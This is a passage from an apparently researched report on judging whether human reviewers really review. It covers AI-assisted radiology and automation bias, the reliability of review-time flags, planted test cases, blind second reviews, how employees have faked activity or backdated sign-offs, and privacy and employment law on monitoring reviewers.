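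These results don't prove that the 16-second readings were adequate. The software also warned radiologists when they were about to mark a highly suspicious image as normal, and 204 cancer diagnoses followed warnings that they accepted. Among the examinations tagged as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 with AI support (20 in 154,891) and 0.23 per 1,000 without it (25 in 107,164). Radiologists may therefore have missed a few cancers by reading faster, though the numbers are small and the two groups of women may have differed. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

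*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which nine radiologists looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans with and without AI. With AI, their average time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, and the share of bulges they found rose from 88% to 97%. But the software also wrongly flagged places in half of the scans, which misled the least experienced readers. They were certain that 63% of these places were normal without AI, but only 23% with it.

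Other results suggest that time alone can't separate people who use such a tool well from those who simply obey it. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading time fell from six seconds to three with no significant change in accuracy. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites a study by Mehrizi and colleagues in which radiologists who correctly rejected a wrong AI suggestion took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 overall. That ten-second difference is too small to identify a careless reading.

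### Innocent explanations and how to test them

A fast reviewer may be an expert, have easy cases, rely on earlier screening, or read only the part that decides the case. Each explanation predicts something that an auditor can check.

| Explanation | What the auditor should find if it is true | What would suggest rubber-stamping instead |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The reviewer catches as many known errors as slower colleagues | She misses errors that her colleagues catch |
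| Easy cases | She slows down when she gets harder cases | She takes the same few seconds for every case |
| Earlier screening | The log shows an earlier reading by her or by someone she may rely on | Nobody opened the file before she signed |
| Reading only the decisive part | She opens that part every time and catches errors in it | She often signs without opening it |

Expertise is hard to judge from a log because practice makes people faster whether or not they stay careful. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the more experienced radiologists tended to be both faster and more accurate, so an auditor who flagged the fastest readers would probably have flagged some of the best.

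Easy cases and earlier screening should make a reviewer faster on some cases but not on others. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI support cut the reading time for normal X-rays from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds but hardly changed the time for X-rays with findings (18.4 seconds without AI and 18.6 with it). A reviewer who accepted every suggestion unread would have had no reason to spend longer on the X-rays with findings.

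How much a reviewer has to read depends on what she must decide. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, radiologists without AI took a median of 38 seconds to read a liver scan when they had to report every abnormal spot, and 18 seconds when they had to report only spots that might be cancer that had spread from the bowel. An auditor who applied the 38-second standard to the narrower task would judge most of its readings too short.

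People can also be wrong about which part is decisive. In a survey at one hospital, *Clinicians' Behavior Toward Radiology Reports*, 43.9% of doctors said they skimmed radiology reports or read only the conclusion, and 36.5% admitted repeatedly making mistakes that a careful reading would have prevented. If a reviewer opens only the summary of each claim, the auditor should also check whether she misses errors elsewhere in the file.

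### How often a flag is right

Suppose one in ten of an insurer's reviews is perfunctory, and the insurer flags every review shorter than some threshold. This flags 90% of the perfunctory reviews, but also 20% of the careful ones, which are short for the innocent reasons above. The table shows the result for 1,000 reviews.

| | Perfunctory | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as too short | 90 | 180 | 270 |
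| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 flagged reviews are perfunctory, so a manager who reprimanded someone for every flag would be wrong two times out of three. The threshold catches nearly all the perfunctory reviews, but careful reviews are so much more common that they make up most of the flags.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common perfunctory reviews are. If half of all reviews were perfunctory, 82% of the flags would be right, but if only 1% were, about 4% would be. The auditor usually doesn't know how common perfunctory reviews are before she starts, so she can't work out from the flags alone how many are right.

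She can make the flags more reliable by lowering the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold catches only half of the perfunctory reviews but flags only 2% of the careful ones. With the original mix, 50 of the 68 flags, or 74%, would be correct, but she would miss the other 50 perfunctory reviews. A threshold set at the minimum plausible time should flag no complete reviews unless the log is wrong or the reviewer had read the material elsewhere.

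Repeated flags are less likely than a single flag to be due to chance, but they can still have a cause other than poor review. A careful reviewer with 40 cases should get about eight flags, so 30 flags need another explanation. If her supervisor sends her only simple renewals, that could explain all 30.

A flag is most useful for deciding which reviews to re-examine. If the auditor re-examines 30 flagged reviews, she can expect to find ten perfunctory ones, compared with three in a random sample of 30. She should still include some unflagged reviews, because otherwise she would miss reviewers who leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

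### Planted test cases

An organisation can test whether a reviewer notices errors by inserting cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with the officers who check X-ray images of bags. According to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, officers decide within seconds whether a bag might contain a prohibited item. Both good and poor officers therefore work fast, so their times alone would not show who misses weapons.

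*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the usual method. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. Many countries require airports to use such a system. It gives officers practice with threats they rarely see and helps supervisors identify officers who miss too many.

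The added images sometimes look unrealistic, so an officer who learns to recognise a badly inserted gun may do well on the test and still miss a real one. Frequent tests can also make people more alert than usual. Backmann and colleagues note that people miss fewer targets when targets are common, so a reviewer who gets a planted error every day may catch a larger share of those than of rare real errors.

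Planted errors can reveal failures that have little to do with haste or lack of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Because the AI system was simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists follow bad advice in ordinary work, but it does show that experts can defer to a machine even when they have the skill to correct it.

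An insurer could similarly add a few invented claims in which the medical report clearly contradicts the application form. It would have to remove them before anyone paid or refused them. Judging an individual reviewer would take more than ten such tests, because a reviewer who catches eight out of ten might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Ten tests per reviewer can show a serious problem across a department of 50 people, but they can't rank those people fairly.

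### Blind second reviews

Planted errors are artificial, so an auditor should also have someone repeat a sample of real reviews. The second reviewer should not know the original decision or how long it took. Otherwise she may agree with the first reviewer, as many nurses did when they checked a colleague's medicines, or look harder for mistakes because the review time seems suspicious.

The Oslo trial shows how to judge whether a reviewer should have caught an error. Radiologists could not see each other's ratings, and in about 30% of the cancers that a pair of readers detected, only one of the two had noticed anything. More than six years later, four radiologists re-examined the images of missed cancers, mixed with 59 normal or harmless cases so that they could not assume every image contained a tumour. They then met, with all the information available, and decided which cancers a reader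 should have caught. Both imaging methods had detected 41 cancers that one of the two readers of the three-dimensional images had missed, and the four radiologists decided that a reader should have caught 39 of them.

The final judgement was not blind, and a tumour is easier to see once its position is known. Even so, trained radiologists in the trial missed many visible cancers after spending a normal amount of time on the images, so not every missed error is proof of rubber-stamping. Disagreement is also common in everyday work. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants found discrepancies in 14.5% of 993 scans that trainee doctors had read, though only 5.6% had discrepancies serious enough to change treatment.

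A blind second review can also test whether the time threshold works. The auditor takes equal samples of flagged and unflagged reviews, has someone repeat them without knowing which were flagged, and compares the error rates. If the flagged reviews contain no more errors than the others, the threshold is not identifying poor decisions, though it may still identify breaches of the rule. The samples have to be fairly large, because the difference between six errors in 50 flagged reviews and three in 50 unflagged ones could easily be due to chance.

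### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Managers often look at the approval rate because it is easy to calculate, but it depends on both the quality of the cases and the quality of the review. Suppose two examiners each review 1,000 claims, of which 50 should be refused.

| | Careful examiner | Careless examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims refused | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Sound claims refused | 5 of 950 | 47 of 950 |
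| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |

Researchers who study detection avoid this problem by counting correct refusals, missed faults, false alarms and correct approvals separately. The careful examiner catches 90% of the faulty claims and the careless one catches 6%, although both approve the same number of claims. To calculate these rates, the auditor has to know which claims were faulty, so she needs planted cases or a second review.

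If she can't get either, she can check whether the approval rate changes with the quality of the claims. Suppose the share of faulty claims rises from 5% to 20% and both examiners work as before. The careful examiner's approval rate would fall to about 82%, while the careless one's would stay at about 95%. A rate that doesn't change when the claims get much worse is more suspicious than a high rate in a single month.

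The German screening data allow a comparison of this kind because the software rated every woman's mammograms, even when the radiologists chose not to use it and never saw its ratings. In those cases, 1.1% of the women whose images it tagged as normal were recalled for further tests, compared with 7.0% of the others. The radiologists were clearly responding to something in the images. If they had seen the tags, they could have produced the same pattern by copying them, so an auditor doing this check with a risk score should use one that the reviewers can't see.

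## How people game effort measures

Utah judges' review times are informative partly because nothing depends on them. A judge who approved a warrant in 40 seconds had no obvious reason to keep it open longer. If an insurer announces that it will discipline examiners for reviews shorter than four minutes, an examiner can avoid discipline by reading for longer or, more easily, by leaving the file open on the screen. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

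Logs may show when examiners are timing their reviews to meet a threshold. Suppose that before an insurer announces a four-minute threshold, 150 of every 1,000 reviews last between three and four minutes and another 150 last between four and five. If those figures change to 10 and 290 after the announcement, examiners are probably extending reviews to reach four minutes. They may be using the extra time to read, so the insurer would have to find out whether they also catch more errors.

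### Ways to distort each measure

| Measure | How a reviewer can distort it | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Leaving the item open while doing something else | No scrolling, or several files open at once |
| Active time | Keeping the keyboard or mouse busy | Far more keystrokes than written text |
| Click trace | Opening every required record and closing it at once | Each record open for about a second |
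| Approval latency | Holding back a decision she has already made | A long gap between her last look at the item and the decision |
| Number of comments | Adding remarks that would suit any item | The same words on many items |
| Mandatory reasons | Typing random letters or always choosing the same reason | Nonsense text, or one reason for every case |

These patterns can also have innocent causes. An examiner may open and close four records quickly because she is looking for one date, or delay a decision to think about it overnight.

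Some ways of gaming effort measures harm other people. If a reviewer delays an approval to make it look careful, a patient may wait another day for treatment. Filler comments waste the time of the programmer who has to answer them. An auditor could count only comments that led to a code change, but reviewers could then ask for trivial changes, such as renaming a variable.

### Simulated keyboard activity

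Several employers have dismissed staff for faking activity on their computers. In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen employees in its wealth- and investment-management unit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024), the bank told an industry regulator that it fired them for "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". Its disclosures do not make clear whether the employees were working from home. Devices that imitate mouse movements cost less than $20, according to InvestmentNews.

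HR Grapevine's *'Tactics to deceive'* (2025) describes a detective in Durham, England, who held down a key on 38 occasions over 12 days, faking activity for 45 of the 85 hours he was logged in. Mondaq's *Police Sacks 50 Keyboard Jammers Who Faked Working From Home*, which summarises reporting by The Times, adds that he pressed the letter "i" more than 16,000 times in one morning, or about 67 times a minute over four hours. Cerner's timer for health records, which counts any minute with more than 15 keystrokes as active, would have counted the whole morning as active.

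In October 2025, Greater Manchester Police announced misconduct investigations into 26 officers, staff and contractors over abnormal keystrokes. The number later rose to 28, according to About Manchester, and the force dismissed four staff members who had each faked thousands of minutes of work. Over three years, police forces across the UK dismissed more than fifty people for faking work at home.

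People can agree on how keystrokes were produced and still disagree about why. Avon and Somerset Police's *Sgt X dismissed without notice after gross misconduct ruling* (2026) concerns a sergeant whose keystroke count was three to eight times that of colleagues in similar roles. She admitted weighing down the keys with a picture frame, but said she did it to stop her laptop going to sleep while she monitored calls on another screen. The panel still found gross misconduct. In Devon and Cornwall, eleven officers faced allegations over a macro, a small program, that kept a computer awake. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *Mark Aldred and Susannah Stevens secure dismissal of gross misconduct allegations* reports that barristers for four of them got the allegations dismissed. A reviewer reading a long report on a laptop that locks after five minutes might use such a program only to keep the laptop unlocked.

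These cases concern whether people were working at all, but the same tricks would distort the active time recorded for a review. The cases are probably a poor guide to how common faking is, because investigators looked for abnormal numbers of keystrokes. Someone who produced about as many as her colleagues would be much harder to find.

### Meaningless reasons for overriding alerts

Some hospitals require doctors to give a reason when they override an alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where doctors had to choose a reason from a menu and then saw a prompt to type one. They chose "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of the overrides and "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert, for another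 43.3%. They typed something in just 13,461 cases, and about 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

The decisions themselves were often sound. Two researchers checked 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. That figure doesn't apply to all 4.2 million overrides, because warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of the total, while the sample included similar numbers of most types of alert. But the researchers judged 86.5% of the sampled duplicate-drug overrides appropriate, so many doctors probably made good decisions without recording why.

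Menus of more specific reasons can produce answers that are just as hard to interpret. In the American study *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides but explained only 18 of those choices. They chose "will monitor as recommended" for almost 44% of all overrides. Similar promises were among the most common reasons in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies.

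When a clinician answers an alert by promising to do something, an auditor can look for evidence that they did it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, which appeared 1,243 times. Clinicians answered "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" 283 times and "will review chart" 188 times. An auditor could use the log to see whether they later entered a new measurement or opened the chart, but could not check the answer "Physician Approved Override" this way.

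### Backdated sign-offs at Deloitte Canada

Auditors sign and date each working paper when they finish or review it. Until November 2016, staff at Deloitte Canada could choose the date. After a software update, the system took the date from the user's computer, so some staff changed the computer's clock. The *Settlement Agreement* between Deloitte and CPA Ontario, the province's accounting body, describes 930 backdated sign-offs in at least 39 audits, by at least 35 people. More than half were made after the firm had issued its audit report but dated before it.

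The firm's own checks often prompted the backdating. CPAB's *Order* (2021), from Canada's audit regulator, describes how a team member would run a program to find missing or inconsistent sign-offs, such as a reviewer's signature dated before the preparer's. Colleagues then added the missing sign-offs with earlier dates. Going Concern's *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers* quotes the US regulator's order, which adds that some auditors deleted sign-offs and replaced them to get the sequence right. A conformance check would therefore have scored the falsified papers higher than the originals.

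The auditors said they wanted the dates to reflect when they had done the work, but CPA Ontario's investigators found that many of the dates did not. Nobody knows how many sign-offs staff backdated, because the computers' event logs went back six months at most and most of the known cases came from a search of about 83,000 emails, which would miss anyone who never mentioned backdating in an email.

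The US regulator fined Deloitte Canada $350,000 in 2021, and the firm later agreed to pay CPA Ontario a $900,000 fine. Such behaviour also occurs at smaller firms. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions Canadian firm over noncooperation with inspections*, the owner of Hay & Watson in Vancouver and his colleagues altered and backdated working papers shortly before an inspection.

### How organisations improve their own figures

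An organisation can make its reviews look better without faking any activity, for example by publishing only the mean review time. A few files left open for hours can raise the mean far above the median, as with Utah's warrant reviews, so the published figure may be accurate and still mislead nearly everyone who reads it.

Another way to game these measures is to log when a reviewer approves an item but not when they open it. The company can then point to a reassuring approval latency of several hours, though that includes the time before the reviewer opened the item. Many systems have never recorded opening times, so their absence is weak evidence of gaming. It would be more suspicious if a company stopped recording them after a critical audit, or began deleting its logs after a few months.

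Speed targets can make the required review impossible. According to a former Cigna doctor, the company's dashboard rewarded speed. Suppose an insurer expects each examiner to finish 60 files a day, each 3,000 words long, but flags any review shorter than 12.6 minutes, the time it takes to read one file. Reading all 60 would take 12.6 hours, and the examiner works for eight. She can satisfy both rules only by keeping more than one file open at a time. Every review would then look long enough, although she had time to read at most 38 files.

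An auditor can detect this by comparing the total open time with the length of the shift. The examiner gamed the measure, but the insurer gave her no honest way to meet both rules. The US Army officers who signed for more training than could fit into the year were in the same position.

### Forced delays and compulsory scrolling

Some software disables the approval button for a set time, or until the reviewer has scrolled to the end of the document. A delay prevents accidental clicks, and the reviewer may read while she waits, but she may also look at her phone. Compulsory scrolling guarantees even less, since she can drag the scroll bar through forty pages in a second or two.

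Both methods also make the log less useful. If the button stays disabled for 30 seconds, an auditor can no longer distinguish a reviewer who would have clicked after two seconds from one who needed half a minute to read. Once everyone has to scroll to the last page, reaching it is no longer evidence of interest in the document.

A ten-second delay on each of the 4.4 million alerts at the two Saudi hospitals would have taken up about 12,000 hours of doctors' time over 31 months, or 13 hours a day. Most of that time would have been spent on warnings about duplicate drugs, which doctors usually had good reason to override.

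The studies of alerts at Duke and in Singapore did not include a forced delay, so their dwell times don't show whether a delay improves reading. An insurer could test this by randomly assigning files to the ordinary screen, a delayed button or compulsory scrolling. It should compare how many planted errors examiners catch, not how long they take, because the delay guarantees longer review times. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the insurer would need about 150 planted errors in each group.

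A fourth group would be worth including, in which examiners must answer a question about the file, such as when the patient's symptoms began, before approving it. They could search for the date and ignore the rest, but they would at least have to open the medical report.

### Defences and what they cost

Faking several measures at once is harder than faking one. A weight on a key produces thousands of keystrokes but no sensible text, and a file left open and unattended produces review time but no scrolling. Comparing measures can also protect honest workers. Hindustan Times' *How to Outsmart AI When It's Tracking Your Workday* describes monitoring software that checks a worker's online status against her calendar, so that a scheduled phone call doesn't look like idleness. But the column advises readers to keep their calendars up to date and aim for about 80% activity, so workers are already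 adapting to the combined measure.

Adding measures usually means watching people more closely. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes a New Jersey lawsuit in which a woman alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions fired her after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day. Such photographs might keep people at their desks, but they would be poor evidence of review, because someone can sit in front of a file without reading it.

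Keeping the threshold private makes it harder for reviewers to stay just above it, although they may work it out by noticing who gets into trouble. Keeping quiet about a loophole is riskier. Before the 2016 update, staff at Deloitte's national office realised that auditors could get around the update by changing their computer clocks. They decided against issuing a warning, partly because it might spread the idea, but auditors discovered the trick anyway. The firm's revised guide had also dropped the instruction to use the actual date of signing. A safer approach is to publish exactly what the review requires and keep private only how the auditor selects cases for checking.

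Tamper-evident logs make later changes visible. In a common design, each entry contains a code calculated from its own content and the previous entry's code, so if someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. An independent party should keep a copy of the latest code, since otherwise a person with full access could recalculate all of them. The method protects only what is already in the log, so it would have preserved Deloitte's false dates. Taking the time from a central server would have addressed that problem more directly.

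Deloitte's experience is a rough test of whether locking the clocks stops backdating. In 2016 its staff concluded that they could neither prevent nor detect clock changes. After an audit partner raised the matter in February 2018, the firm found a way within weeks to block the changes, and it introduced the lock in March. The known backdating then nearly stopped, although at least one partner continued until May. The lock may not be the only reason, because the firm also reminded all auditors of the rule that March.

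Random checks of substance, such as planted test cases and blind second reviews, are harder to game because the reviewer has to find the error, but they take expert time. If a second review takes 12 minutes, repeating 2% of 10,000 reviews takes 40 hours. The auditor should choose cases for second review at random after the first reviewers have made their decisions, so that they can't save their effort for those cases.

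Employers can also reduce the temptation to cheat by using review times to plan staffing rather than to rank people. This doesn't remove every incentive, because examiners who want more colleagues have a reason to leave files open for longer. The evidence that using the times this way reduces gaming is indirect. A better test would compare departments that discipline people over their review times with similar departments that use the times only for staffing, and count the planted errors that each misses.

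## Privacy, employment law and the duty to prove review

An insurer that wants to prove its examiner read a file needs a record of what she opened and for how long. The same record lets the insurer monitor her work to the second. In Europe, both the duty to prove review and its limits come largely from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has special rules for decisions made without real human involvement and restricts what employers may record about their reviewers.

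### When human review counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that permit such decisions. An organisation can also stay outside the rule by having a person take the decision, but whether it does depends on what that person does. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that British and European regulators expect reviewers to check the system's recommendation and not to apply it "routinely".

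The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The company argued that its employees had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court concluded that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. The court also ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the drivers. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber later incurred penalties for not doing so in two drivers' cases.

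In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022 without warning or human involvement. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) traces the case to complaints by 171 French drivers. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's response that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed.

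A company accused of deactivating people without human involvement needs log entries showing that an employee handled each case before the deactivation. If the accusation is that the review was symbolic, the company has to show which trips or messages the employee examined, and that she had the time and authority to reach a different conclusion.

### What regulators accept as evidence

British law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The guidance's five main criteria set no minimum review time or override rate, but the ICO tells organisations to record how a person took part. The table compares the criteria with what a log can show.

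| The reviewer should | Evidence from a log | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Review the decision while she can still affect the outcome | She opened the case before the decision took effect | Planted errors that she caught |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Some of her overrides changed the result | The written procedure |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Nobody routinely reversed her overrides | Interviews with staff |
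| Understand the system and its limits | None | Training records |
| Take the relevant data into account | She opened the relevant records | Her written reasons |

The ICO also says that occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. An auditor may still examine only a sample of the reviews, provided that a person reviewed every decision.

The ICO asked employers about software that scores job applicants. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought the software only supported their managers' decisions, but that the evidence often suggested otherwise. In its case study, a manager looks properly at candidates the software marks green but only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

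An average review time would hide a difference between the time a manager spends on candidates the software rates green and those it rates red. Suppose the manager spends six minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 80 red ones. The average is about 74 seconds, which might pass for a quick but real review, even though four-fifths of the candidates had almost none. The employer should therefore calculate review times separately for each score the software gives.

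This guidance may still change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation on the draft closed in May 2026, and a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. In 2025, the Dutch authority consulted on its own draft guidance, which treats time pressure on reviewers as a threat to meaningful intervention. An employer that allows 30 seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to review would have trouble meeting that standard, even if its logs were accurate.

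### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds explicit logging duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

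None of these articles contains a general requirement to record how long the overseer looked at each case. The Act's rules on remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, come closest. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. From that entry, an auditor could learn who confirmed the match, but not whether either person compared the faces.

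Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act could also apply to monitoring reviewers, because it classes AI that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. An insurer that used AI to score its examiners' effort would have to tell the examiners and their representatives beforehand, and have a person oversee the scores. A count of reviews shorter than four minutes would probably not qualify as AI.

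### Limits on watching reviewers

An insurer that wants to time its examiners needs a legal basis under the GDPR, as does any employer that records how its staff work. Consent is rarely suitable, because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. Many employers rely instead on their legitimate interests, which they have to weigh against the worker's rights.

| Limit | Question for the insurer |
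|---|---|
| Purpose | Is it using the times to check reviews, as it said, or also to set pay? |
| Necessity | Would repeating a sample of reviews find the same problem? |
| Proportionality | Does it need every keystroke, or only openings and decisions? |
| Notice | Do examiners know what the log records and who sees it? |
| Retention | Why does it need each entry for as long as it keeps it? |
| Consultation | Have staff representatives had the say that national law gives them? |

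In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in the engineer's favour. It criticised the Romanian courts for not establishing whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

Consultation rights vary by country and are especially strong in Germany, where an elected works council has a say in introducing technology for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Claims software that records when each examiner opens a file would normally be covered, so an insurer should negotiate with the works council before measuring review times.

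### Amazon's 1.25-second indicator

A dispute over Amazon's French warehouses tested these limits on measures much like those for review work. Workers there use handheld scanners to record each item they move, and Amazon calculated indicators of speed, quality and inactivity from the scans. In December 2023 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined the company €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes the three indicators that it considered illegal:

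| Indicator | What triggered it |
|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | A worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one |
| "Idle time" | The scanner was inactive for ten minutes or more |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | The scanner was inactive for between one and ten minutes |

CNIL accepted that Amazon needed the scanners to run its warehouses, but objected that the first indicator monitored workers to the nearest second and that the other two could force them to justify even a very short interruption. It noted that Amazon already had many other real-time figures for quality and safety. CNIL also objected that Amazon kept all the data and indicators for 31 days. It said weekly statistics for each employee would be enough to assess and train workers.

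The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, overturned much of this on December 23, 2025 and reduced the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court found all three indicators lawful. The first was used to find storage errors and did not impose a working speed. The second ignored shorter pauses, and the third covered only the periods around scheduled breaks. But Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for 31 days, so the court upheld that breach. Amazon did not contest other breaches, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly.

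By then Amazon had already announced changes. BCLP's *Employee monitoring* (2024), a law firm's commentary, says that after the fine the company chose to switch off the 1.25-second indicator and raise the idle threshold from ten minutes to thirty.

The 1.25-second indicator works like a minimum plausible time for storing an item. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per denial would be below that threshold. The ruling therefore suggests that a French insurer could lawfully flag implausibly short reviews to find and correct errors. The insurer would have a weaker case if it used the flag to set pay, and courts outside France may rule differently.

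The idle-time indicator is less suitable for review work, because an examiner who doesn't click for ten minutes may be reading.

The ruling on retention need not conflict with the AI Act's six-month minimum, because the two rules concern different data. Amazon kept detailed performance indicators for each worker, while the Act requires a log of what an AI system did. An insurer could similarly keep the opening time, the decision time and the list of opened records with each claim for as long as the patient can appeal, but delete each examiner's daily statistics after a few weeks.

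### Fewer limits in the United States

American federal law leaves employers largely free to time their employees' work in company software. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts the interception of messages but makes exceptions for consent and ordinary business use. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, but they do not also have to show that the monitoring is necessary. The dashboard that Debby Day described at Cigna, which managers allegedly used to decide on raises, would face much closer scrutiny in France.

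California's law is closer to Europe's. The state's privacy act has fully covered employees' data since 2023 and requires businesses to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. From January 2027, its rules on automated decisions will also define human involvement. Under that definition, the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A Californian employer may then face the same conflict as a European one, because it will need evidence that its reviewers did this analysis.

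### When logs end up in court

Lawyers now use hospital audit logs to question how clinicians did their work, as in the *Gilbert* case and the Florida radiology lawsuit. Logs can also help a careful clinician, for example by showing that she opened a test result minutes after it arrived.

Lawyers usually ask for these records only after a patient has been harmed. Reading times for similar scans that were read correctly would help show whether a short review was unusual, but by then the hospital may have deleted them or be unable to share them without exposing other patients' data.

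A court can order an employer to produce its staff's review times even if the employer has promised not to use them for discipline. Once the employer expects a lawsuit, it can't safely delete the records, because American courts can penalise the destruction of evidence. A hospital that wants to keep detailed logs for only a short time should therefore adopt a routine deletion schedule before any dispute and suspend it when one arises.

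European law gives reviewers some protection from outsiders who want their names. In the *Pankki S* case (2023), a bank customer in Finland asked which employees had looked at his data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that he could learn when and why they had done so, but could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights. Even then, the employees' rights had to be taken into account.

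### Naming individual reviewers

France has gone further for judges. A 2019 law bans reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, and violations are punishable by up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling judges could expose them to pressure or encourage people to seek out favourable courts.

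The Utah study identified judges only by number. The French rule covers the use of identities as well as their publication, so the study might still have broken it by comparing judges by career background. Numbering also doesn't guarantee anonymity, because in a district with few judges, people at the courthouse may recognise one from his workload or years in office.

The case for publishing names is strongest for officials with power over others, such as judges who approve searches. Utah's voters periodically decide whether judges stay in office, and if they knew each judge's review times, they could take the large differences into account.

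Readers could easily misread the figures, since a fast judge may have had easier applications. A published ranking would also give judges a reason to leave applications open on the screen.

The French worry about people choosing their judge also applies to Utah, but some officers there waited for a judge they preferred even without published figures. Publishing figures would mainly help people who lacked those officers' inside knowledge, but it could also show more officers which judges approve fastest.

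For most reviewers, these risks outweigh the benefits. An insurance examiner holds no public office, and a patient who wants to challenge a denial needs the log of her own claim rather than a ranking of the staff. For judges, a reasonable compromise is to publish the spread of review times in each district and give the names to a supervisory body. That body could have someone repeat a sample of the fastest reviews blind, and publicly name a judge only if those reviews were poor.

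### Less intrusive designs

An organisation can check reviews with less surveillance, but each restriction makes some failures harder to detect.

| Design | What it protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Team totals | Individual reviewers' times | One careless person in a careful team |
| Detailed logs for a random sample of cases | Most of each person's working day | Rare failures, and cases outside the sample |
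| Short retention | Reviewers' past behaviour | Problems that surface months later |
| Separation from discipline | Careful reviewers with short times | Time in which a careless reviewer continues |

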